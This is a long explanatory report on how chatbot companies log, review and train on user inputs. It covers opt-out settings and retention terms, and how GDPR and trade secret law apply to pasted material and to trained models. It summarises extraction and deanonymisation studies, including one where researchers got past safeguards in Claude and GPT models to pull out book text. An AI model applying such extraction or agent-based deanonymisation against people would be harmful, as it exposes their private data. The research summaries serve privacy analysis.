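# Privacy law and AI training on user data: what protects personal and business information

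## How information given to an AI service can end up in a trained model

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. The information people and firms give these services is called input, and it includes typed questions, uploaded files, code, recordings and documents from a connected mailbox. The company behind the service needs the input to produce an answer, but may also keep the input, let people read it, or use it for training. Training uses examples to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, and what the model learns persists after the examples are gone.

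Companies have a growing reason to train on what their customers enter. King, Klyman and colleagues report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that developers have already collected most of the English text they can get from the web. Customer input gives them a new source. Customers also tell a chatbot more than they would enter in a web form or search box, because they describe the circumstances around their question and often attach documents.

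An employee of a manufacturer might paste a supplier contract into a consumer chatbot and ask for a summary. The contract might contain a pricing formula that both firms keep secret and a note that a named manager at the supplier is on leave with a serious illness. The employee wouldn't want either detail passed on, but probably wouldn't think about that.

Something close to this seems to have happened at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Politico reported in January 2026 that the agency's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. In a letter to the director, Senator Grassley (2026) asked whether anyone had tried to contact OpenAI about removing the documents. How much removal would achieve depends on how far they had moved toward being used in training.

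### From the keyboard to the training set

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual route. It is an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The employee's text goes through the company's website or app to a model on the company's servers, or on those of a cloud firm it hires. Software there splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model computes a summary from them. The model's weights don't change while it does this, so it does not learn the contract by summarising it.

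The same holds for a chatbot that mentions the contract again the next morning. Many services give the model earlier chats or stored documents along with each new question. The model then works from that text, which is closer to looking something up in a file than to learning it.

After the service answers, the company may log the input and the answer to find errors and weak responses. The contract is now a stored record that could be exposed in a breach, read by a curious employee or mishandled by a careless contractor. The EDPB report adds that logs built up over time can reveal patterns about an organisation. This risk matters more to firms than to individuals. A year of questions from a purchasing department, for example, would show a good deal about how it negotiates.

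People may read some of these records. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some from outside firms, see a subset of chats. They judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses the suggestions to improve its models. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. So a stranger could read both the formula and the note about the manager, whether or not any training follows.

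The company may then select the chat for a training set. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of data: the public internet, partner firms, and a third source that includes information from users. OpenAI (2025) describes separating conversations from user accounts and masking personal information with a purpose-built filter before training. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, that company also removes the link to the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Removing the link to the account helps the employee whose account it is, but not the manager named in the text, who may never have used the service.

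OpenAI has released a small model for this masking, Privacy Filter, and disclosed that it uses an adapted version in its own work, which makes it easier to judge how much the masking helps. The public version marks eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets", such as passwords and the keys that let one program call another. In OpenAI's worked example, the model masks the names, launch date, file number and contact details in an email about a product launch, but leaves in the fact that a launch is coming on a revised timeline.

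A filter with those categories should mask the manager's name in the supplier contract. It has no category for an illness or a pricing formula, so both would probably remain, although OpenAI's internal version may be set up differently. On a standard test, the filter also missed about 2% of the personal details it was meant to find. It can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text before someone adapts it. In one such test, its score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 54%, rising to 96% after further training on a small sample. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

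### Why deleting the log does not undo training

During training, the model tries to predict the next token in an example, and a program then shifts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. OpenAI's own illustration is the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. After a vast number of such corrections it favours "right" or "around". In its simplest form, each correction follows the rule

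w′ = w − η∇L(w, x)

where w stands for the current weights, x for the example, L for the size of the model's error on that example, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. The new weights w′ are the starting point for the next example.

If a supplier contract pasted into an AI service is used as a training example, it changes the model's weights slightly, and every later correction builds on those changed weights. By the end of training, the contract's effect is mixed with that of millions of other texts, and the model has no separate entry for the contract that an engineer could delete. Deleting the pasted text from the company's storage therefore doesn't change the trained model's weights.

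OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the data they train on, but the EDPB report lists memorisation, in which a model stores training data in a form that can come out again, among the risks of the training stage. Either way, the log and the model are separate, so erasing one does not affect the other.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user deletes disappears from their visible history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days, and the company will not use it to train future models. However, the chat remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. If an employee shares information by mistake and deletes the chat three weeks later, the deletion will not remove it from a training run that began using it after two weeks, or from the resulting model. Opting out of training also works only going forward. Under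 OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it applies to new conversations.

Deleting a chat may not remove it from the log. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years after the user deletes them, because it has already disconnected those copies from the user's account.

### Answering, retention, safety monitoring and training

Much confusion about AI and privacy comes from treating four different uses of an input as one.

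| Use | What the company does with the pasted contract | Does it change a model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Runs the text through a model and returns a summary | No |
| Retention | Keeps a copy of the text and the summary for some period | No |
| Safety monitoring | Scans the chat for misuse, sometimes with human reviewers | Not by itself, but flagged chats can train safety models |
| Training | Uses the text, or people's judgements of the answer, as examples | Yes |

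A company can retain an input without training on it. When a Gemini user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours to respond to the user and to protect its service and the public. It does not train on those chats unless the user sends feedback.

Safety monitoring can override even a promise to retain no data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period, from June 2026, for everything customers send to its most capable models. The rule applies even to organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Its staff cannot read the stored text by default, and the company logs each time an approved reviewer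 does. The safety reason is serious and the access fairly narrow, but firms that chose the service because it kept nothing now have data on its servers.

Information collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Anthropic may use consumer chats that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safety team, and it lists this use separately from training on chats that users have agreed to share. Users can more easily share data by accident when they send feedback. If the employee has switched off saved activity in Gemini but then sends feedback on the summary, Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and use them to develop its machine-learning technology. A promise not to train on user data is therefore separate from a promise not to keep it. Each has its own exceptions, and which of them a company makes varies by product and setting.

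### Personal data and business confidential information

How the law treats each piece of information in the contract depends first on whether it is about a person, a distinction the employee would be unlikely to think of.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *General provisions*, a copy of its opening chapter published by Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable indirectly, without a name, and the information need not be secret or embarrassing. The note about the manager plainly qualifies, and it is also data concerning health, which gets stricter protection. Masking the name may not change that. Under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), data remain personal if someone could tie them back to the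 person by means reasonably likely to be used, and many people in the trade could work out which manager at that supplier is on leave. Only anonymous information, which can no longer be tied to a person in this way, falls outside the rules.

The pricing formula does not relate to a living person. The GDPR expressly excludes data about companies as such, so it does not protect the formula, however valuable the formula is. The formula is business confidential information, meaning non-public information that has commercial value to an organisation, whether or not it concerns a particular person.

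Removing identifying details from data can satisfy a privacy lawyer yet leave valuable business information intact. The technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records with every name and serial number removed. The vendor's system can still learn which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown three weeks ahead. If the vendor then sells that system to the manufacturer's rivals, the rivals benefit from the records without seeing them. Brown calls this a knowledge leak. Contracts that cover only who owns the data and when the vendor must delete it do little to prevent such leaks.

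The GDPR also distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how personal data are processed, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The same company can be either. When a business buys Anthropic's commercial service, Anthropic describes the customer as the controller and itself as the processor. When a consumer agrees to let Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic uses the data for its own purpose, as a controller does. The account the employee used therefore affects who must answer to the manager.

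Four kinds of law could apply to the pasted contract:

- Data protection law protects people against the processing of information about them without a lawful ground, and gives them rights over it even when someone else supplied it.
- Consumer protection law protects customers against unfair or deceptive treatment. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, warned that a company may break it by quietly rewriting its terms, with retroactive effect, to allow AI training.
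- Trade secret law protects information that has value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) and the U.S. Code (2021) define it in similar terms. It guards against wrongful acquisition, use and disclosure, and in the EU, as EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* sets out, that includes use in breach of a contractual limit.
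- Contract protects whatever the parties have promised each other, and in general only between those parties.

A confidentiality clause in the supply contract would bind the manufacturer, which has just disclosed the formula, but not the chatbot company, which never signed the contract. The chatbot company's own terms of service are an agreement with the employee, and the supplier is not a party to them. The manager has no contract with the chatbot company, at least none covering this chat, and so depends on statutory rights.

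The user submitted both pieces of information together. Which of them does the law protect, against whom, and at what stage between submission and their incorporation into the model's weights?

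## Finding out whether a service trains on what is entered

Before the supplier or the manager can rely on any of those laws, they need to know whether the chatbot company trains on the contract. They can't inspect its training data, but they can read what the company has promised in its terms, privacy policy and help pages. Those promises vary by account.

### Reading the terms in order

The first thing to check is the type of account, because the answer can depend on it. Anthropic, for example, has two help pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, and a search may lead to either. On the page for consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max), the company says it will train on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. On the page for commercial products, it promises not to train by default. Those products include Claude for Work and the API, which a firm's own software uses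 to call the model.

Paying doesn't always get a customer the stricter promise. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays but still has consumer terms. For its API, however, Google does make the promise depend on billing. The April 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* promises that Google won't use prompts to improve its products if the project behind them has an active billing account, but that promise doesn't cover projects without one.

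The next things to check are the default and the setting that changes it. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have their own control. The Codex setting, "Include environments", determines whether OpenAI can train on extra context from the user's coding environment. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal does not change this setting. Google also has a separate setting for audio and live video in Gemini, which is off by default.

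Even if a company promises not to train on inputs, it matters how long it keeps them, because a later policy change can only affect data it still has. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes most material sent through its API within 30 days. If its systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, it can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven.

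OpenAI also keeps API logs for up to 30 days. It offers approved customers "zero data retention", which leaves their content out of those logs, but some features still store content. If a firm uploads the supplier contract through the API's file-storage function, OpenAI keeps the file until the firm deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the firm has set, even with zero retention switched on.

The exceptions are often further down the page or on a different page. Feedback is probably the easiest to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic has a similar exception for both consumer and commercial customers, and keeps the conversation for up to five years. An employee at a firm with a commercial contract could therefore release the pricing formula for training by clicking thumbs down on a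 bad summary.

Safety work is another exception. Anthropic may use flagged Claude chats to train safety models. OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme that gives users access for more sensitive work, and may use Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models even when the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this strengthens its safeguards against cyber misuse, but people who join such a programme may well have more confidential material than most.

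Settings may also not cover anonymised or aggregated data. Google says its Gemini activity settings do not control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. If the contract permits, Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer.

The last thing to check is how opting out affects data the company has already collected or used. No opt-out removes data from a model already trained on it, but companies differ on stored chats they have not yet used for training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning training off also keeps previously stored chats out of future training runs. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, so it could still train on older ones later.

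### What six companies disclosed in 2025

King and colleagues read 28 documents this way, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the policies a new user would see. They needed six documents to cover OpenAI alone.

To compare the companies, the researchers sorted the documents' contents into fixed categories. They took most of these from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow when they serve Californians. The act requires a company to disclose what kinds of personal information it collects, from where, why, and who else receives it. The researchers added categories for matters that existing privacy laws don't capture, such as the use of chats as training data. A second team member reviewed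 each person's work.

The researchers found that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written privacy policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon might keep users' submissions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models".

All six companies also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the researchers' comparison table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chat data with no time limit.

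Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google said it did so for teenagers who opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this from the lack of a separate rule for users aged 13 to 17, which is weaker evidence than Google's own statement. The paper is inconsistent about whether Amazon accepts users that young. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't allow them to have accounts, although it did not verify anyone's age.

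Some companies also took training data from their other products. Microsoft named its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with ads as sources. Meta named posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. So checking a chatbot's terms isn't enough for someone who also uses the same company's search engine or social network.

King and colleagues read companies' policies but did not observe what the companies did with the data. When a company wrote that it "may" train on something, they generally assumed that it did unless the company said otherwise. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it could overstate how much training takes place. Policies can also leave out things that matter to users. The researchers cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information,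 and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

### Defaults and retention in late 2026

Training by default was still common in late 2026. According to EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from a US digital rights group, many AI companies collect data on how people use their tools and try to improve the tools with it unless the user opts out. The comparison below covers the main consumer and business services. The Microsoft and Meta entries date from May 2025.

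| Service | Trains by default? | How to change this | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (OpenAI) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | No fixed limit; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise (OpenAI) | No | The organisation can opt in | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
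| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | No | The organisation can opt in | Logs up to 30 days; some stored files until deleted |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user declines | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to five years if training is on |
| Claude for Work (Anthropic) | No | The customer can opt in | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
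| Claude API (Anthropic) | No | The customer can opt in | Usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini app (Google) | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses; longer if auto-delete is off |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 (King and colleagues) | Yes | The user can opt out | For a limited period |
| Meta AI, 2025 (King and colleagues) | Yes | No clear way to opt out | No fixed limit |

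The retention periods leave out the exceptions for feedback, flagged chats and legal duties. Unlike most, Microsoft's consumer policy excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, so pasting the text of the supplier contract into the chat could have allowed training on it where attaching the file would not.

King and colleagues did not study xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, so a Grok user would have to take the same steps with xAI's terms.

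### How Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 and 2026

A correct reading of a service's terms can be out of date within months. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. That August, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it was giving users "the choice" to let it use their data. Wheeler (2025), who writes for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, describes the same change differently. Her *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user disabled the setting.

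Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms, and after that they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic could keep their data for five years, compared with 30 days if they didn't. The new terms covered only new chats and old chats that a user resumed. Under consumer protection law, whether a company can change its terms like this depends partly on how it tells its customers.

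Anthropic left commercial customers out of the 2025 change, but in June 2026 it changed the terms for some of them too. It introduced the 30-day retention rule, which overrode agreements not to keep any data, with two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is widely available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule applied to both, even when customers used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic hoped to detect misuse, including data extortion campaigns.

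Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported in September 2026 that some large customers of AI companies had limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks (*Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*). They feared that the AI companies would train on their intellectual property.

The published terms don't bear out that fear, because they changed how long Anthropic kept business data and did not say that it would train on it. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. But a firm that had relied on Anthropic having no copy of its data now had to rely on Anthropic's promise about how it would use that copy. I think caution was reasonable for the most sensitive material, even if the promise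 is true.

Customers also worried about metadata, information about how they use a service. According to Tom's Hardware, both OpenAI and Anthropic collect it from business customers, and it is hard to find out exactly what it contains. OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how people use its services. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises usage data, and does not train on it. Customers could judge these assurances more easily if the companies published a list of what they collect.

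Anthropic responded to complaints about retention by letting customers hold the data themselves. Customers can store prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the text for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read it. Anthropic says it developed this system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of a similar system with early customers that August. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by November 23.

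While it introduces the system, Anthropic is letting eligible firms use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this arrangement is temporary, and the company may change or withdraw it. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. A firm that checked its terms when it signed up therefore has to check them again when its staff start using a new model.

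### Work material on personal accounts

A firm can negotiate good terms and still have its information handled under consumer terms, because the terms depend on the account used, not the subject matter. Suppose the manufacturer has bought ChatGPT Enterprise, but the employee pastes the supplier contract into a personal ChatGPT Plus account. The manufacturer's agreement doesn't cover that chat, so OpenAI can train on the contract unless the employee has turned training off.

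Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works with both consumer and commercial accounts. If a developer signs in with a personal Pro or Max subscription, consumer terms apply to whatever they work on, including their employer's code. If they have also allowed training, Anthropic may keep those coding sessions for up to five years.

An employer has little control over an account that an employee opened privately, because the administrator of a company workspace can set policies only for accounts in that workspace. If the employee leaves, the chats may stay in the personal account.

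Strict rules could make the problem worse. Anthropic also offers Fable in its own Claude apps, so if a firm bans Fable at work over the 30-day retention rule, an employee might use it through a personal account. Anthropic may train on what is entered there, whereas by default it doesn't train on what is entered through the firm's account. A ban probably works better if employees also have an approved service that is good enough for the job.

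Connected documents need a separate check. Anthropic says that it does not train on raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, but it may train on material that someone copies from a connected document into the chat, if the account allows training. The data it may use also includes data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. An employee who opens a confidential page with that tool might not think of this as giving the page to a chatbot.

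### Unclear words such as "improve our services"

Many policies are hard to interpret even after the reader has found the right account and setting. A company can "improve" a service by fixing a crash, measuring how often people retry a question, or training a model on their chats. Only the last changes a model's weights. Amazon's Nova notice is fairly clear because it mentions AI models. Google's statement about using anonymised data to improve its services is less clear because it doesn't specify the kind of improvement.

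A provider that says "We do not train on your data by default" may still train on it after an administrator opts in or an employee sends feedback. OpenAI, for example, lets organisations that use its API share their inputs and outputs for training, and they can choose to do this for a single project. The security team might therefore read the company-wide terms correctly and not know that one product team has opted in.

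A more useful question is whether the company uses the input, the answer or anything derived from them to adjust the weights of any model, including safety models. The reply should name the product and account type and list any exceptions. If the company will say only that it uses data to improve its services, that wording allows training, and an employee with a confidential contract should assume that the company might train on it.

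## Deciding whether the inputs and the trained model count as personal data

The manager named in the supplier contract has data protection rights against the chatbot company only if the company holds personal data about them. It might hold such data in the pasted text, in the model it trained on that text, or in both. A chat can be personal data even if the model trained on it is not, so the two need to be assessed separately.

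### Testing the inputs

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a living person and someone can identify that person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists what regulators should consider, including how much time and money identification would take, what other information is available and what technology exists at the time. The same text can therefore become personal data later, as better software makes identification easier.

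In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on both parts of the definition in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning it had replaced the identifying details but could restore them. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them.

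The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a personal opinion by its nature relates to its author, so the EDPS didn't have to analyse what each comment was about (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, press release, 2025). By the same reasoning, if the employee types "this supplier is overcharging us" above the pasted contract, the remark is information about the employee.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments would not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to work out who wrote them. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, calls this the "relative" approach. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the body collecting the data can identify people at the time of collection. The case arose under a separate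 regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the regulation's definitions match those in the GDPR.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they separate chats from user accounts before training. Under the ruling, they would still have to tell users about the training, because they could identify the account holder when they collected the chat. An outside contractor that receives only masked chats might be in Deloitte's position, provided the text doesn't identify the person. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal still under negotiation, would change the definition of personal data.

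### When removing names is enough

Removing names doesn't make data anonymous when the remaining details fit only one person and someone can look them up. Identifying someone this way used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could do it. They selected 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Since the legal test takes cost and time into account, that price makes it harder to argue that nobody would try to identify people in the data.

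Masking software looks for names, places and organisations, but ordinary phrases can identify a person too. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one AI model had already identified. After standard masking, at least one model could still name the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in combinations such as a job, a project and the years someone spent on it.

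The risk varied a lot by occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's university, field and publications are indexed online and together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Swapping true details for plausible false ones worked better than masking and cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but a contract altered this way is not much use.

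Both studies used people who had posted a lot about themselves online, so the rates would be lower for most chatbot users. Wen and Li also tested their method on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs, but had no list of true identities to check them against.

Once the names are removed, a request to make an email more polite could probably have come from any of millions of people. But if the note in the supplier contract still gives the supplier's name, the manager's job title and the month their leave began, a web search might identify the manager. Removing the supplier's name too would make this harder for strangers, but people in a small trade might still recognise the product and work out who the manager is.

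### Why information about a company falls outside the GDPR

The pricing formula relates to two companies rather than a person, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition, even if the companies are easy to identify. The manager's office phone number meets that part because it relates to the manager.

A document, and sometimes a single sentence, can contain both company information and personal data. "The price is cost plus 14%" is company information. "The manager agreed to cost plus 14% after two weeks of pressure" also relates to the manager. The manager could use the GDPR to ask what the chatbot company holds about that negotiation, but the supplier couldn't use it to get the formula back. Information about very small firms is harder to classify. A one-person business's income may also be its owner's income, so the figure can relate to a natural person.

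### Two regulators' answers on the trained model

In September 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that December that it does not always, and that regulators must decide case by case. Some models plainly contain personal data, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. In other models, information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody designed the model to give it out.

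The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it meets two conditions. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user would obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for "any data subject", so a model that fails either one for a single person is not anonymous.

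The company has to support a claim of anonymity with records. Under the opinion, regulators should look at how the company chose and filtered its sources, how it tested the model, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one record. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. If the records don't let the regulator confirm that the measures worked, it can conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

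Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information reached a different answer. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. In its main example, a model splits the name of a made-up person, Mia Müller, into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one token is to follow another. "Mü" might be followed by "ller", or by "he" to make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The paper contrasts these fragments with information the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person.

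Which regulator is right affects both people's rights and firms' obligations. On Hamburg's view, people cannot request access to the model itself or demand that a company erase them from it, but they keep those rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Hamburg's view also means that a firm can store a model on its own server without processing personal data, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Hamburg accepts that the training must comply with the GDPR.

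The token argument is weak on its own. A computer also stores an ordinary letter as numbers, and nobody thinks that takes the letter outside the GDPR. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. Hamburg's better reply is that a key turns an encrypted file back into the complete original, while no key restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but the GDPR protects each person's information separately, so a model that had lost nearly all its training data but could still produce one woman's phone number would still contain that information about her.

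The law firm Vischer (2024) takes a position in between. In its view, a model contains the few personal data that appeared often enough in training for it to memorise them, and a user can retrieve them with the right prompt. Whether someone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) develops a similar idea into a definition that researchers can test. It defines personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value that someone could recover by querying the model. An example is the link between the manager, health and "seriously ill".

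Hamburg also argues that models reproduce training data mostly under targeted attack, that attacks take expertise and money, and that checking the results requires access to the training data. Deliberately bypassing a company's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. If so, extraction is not a means "reasonably likely to be used". Unlike the token argument, this practical argument depends on facts that researchers can measure.

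### What researchers have recovered from models

In early extraction studies from 2021 to 2023, researchers found licences, code and other much-copied text in GPT-2's output, and later got an early ChatGPT model to produce passages of training text up to about 4,000 characters long. The ChatGPT queries cost about $200, but Hamburg's data protection authority objected that this figure left out the researchers' time and skill.

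Newer results make that objection harder to sustain, at least for famous texts. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models then in public use (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

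The researchers had to get past safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. The main part of the Gemini run cost $2.44. As a check, they tried a novel published after the companies had finished gathering the models' training data, and recovered nothing from it.

Most of the other runs produced 10% of a book or less, and the researchers chose books they expected models to have memorised. Copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it are all over the internet. The study shows that the weights of a deployed model can hold very long texts, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would memorise a contract that one employee pasted once.

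Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *On the Privacy of LLMs* because they studied real contact details and counted how often each one appeared. They used seven open models whose training data included emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They generated 315,000 outputs, checked every email address and phone number in them against the training data, and recovered 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers.

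| Times the address appears in the training data | Addresses in the data | Addresses recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The rate for phone numbers followed the same pattern, rising from 1.4% for those that appeared once to 26.3% for those that appeared at least 46 times. Repetition made little difference up to about 13 appearances but a large difference after that. An address in an email signature can easily appear that often, because every reply copies it.

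Larger models also produced more real addresses. Within one family of models that differed only in size, a model nine times larger produced about 40 times as many. But the largest model in the study had six billion weights, which is small by current standards, and all seven models are several years old.

The Enron results support Hamburg's warning that a model can produce convincing personal details by chance. In one set of runs, a model wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses, of which only 27 were in the Enron data. Even some of the real ones may have been guesses, since many Enron addresses were a first name, a dot and a surname. But the results undermine another of Hamburg's points, because the researchers didn't need special access or knowledge of the emails. For extracting addresses, prompts with no real email text worked about as well as prompts taken from the training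 data.

The EDPB also asks what a model might reveal by accident. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested this on three open models whose full training data they could search. At most 3 in 10,000 outputs were long word-for-word copies of training text when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompts were the openings of real training documents. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models often copied as much as they did when given document openings, but mostly licences, code and templates. Accidental leaks therefore happen, but they seem to consist mainly of text that isn't sensitive.

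Current models can also identify people without repeating any text. Wen and Li ran part of their test with web search switched off, so the models had to rely on their weights. Three open models from 2026, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. To do that, a model must have kept some link between a person's name and the details of their career. That is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's claim that training removes every reference to a specific individual.

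This evidence suggests that language models can contain personal data, so the EDPB's case-by-case approach fits better than the claim that they never do. Hamburg's concern about the effort needed to extract data still matters for obscure people, whose details are much harder to get out.

### A fact that appears in one chat

The manager's illness may appear in a single chat. The Enron study is fairly reassuring about facts like that, because the models reproduced about 1 in 600 of the addresses that appeared once in their training data. Staufer also notes that models tend to blur rarely mentioned people together, which makes details about any one of them harder to reconstruct.

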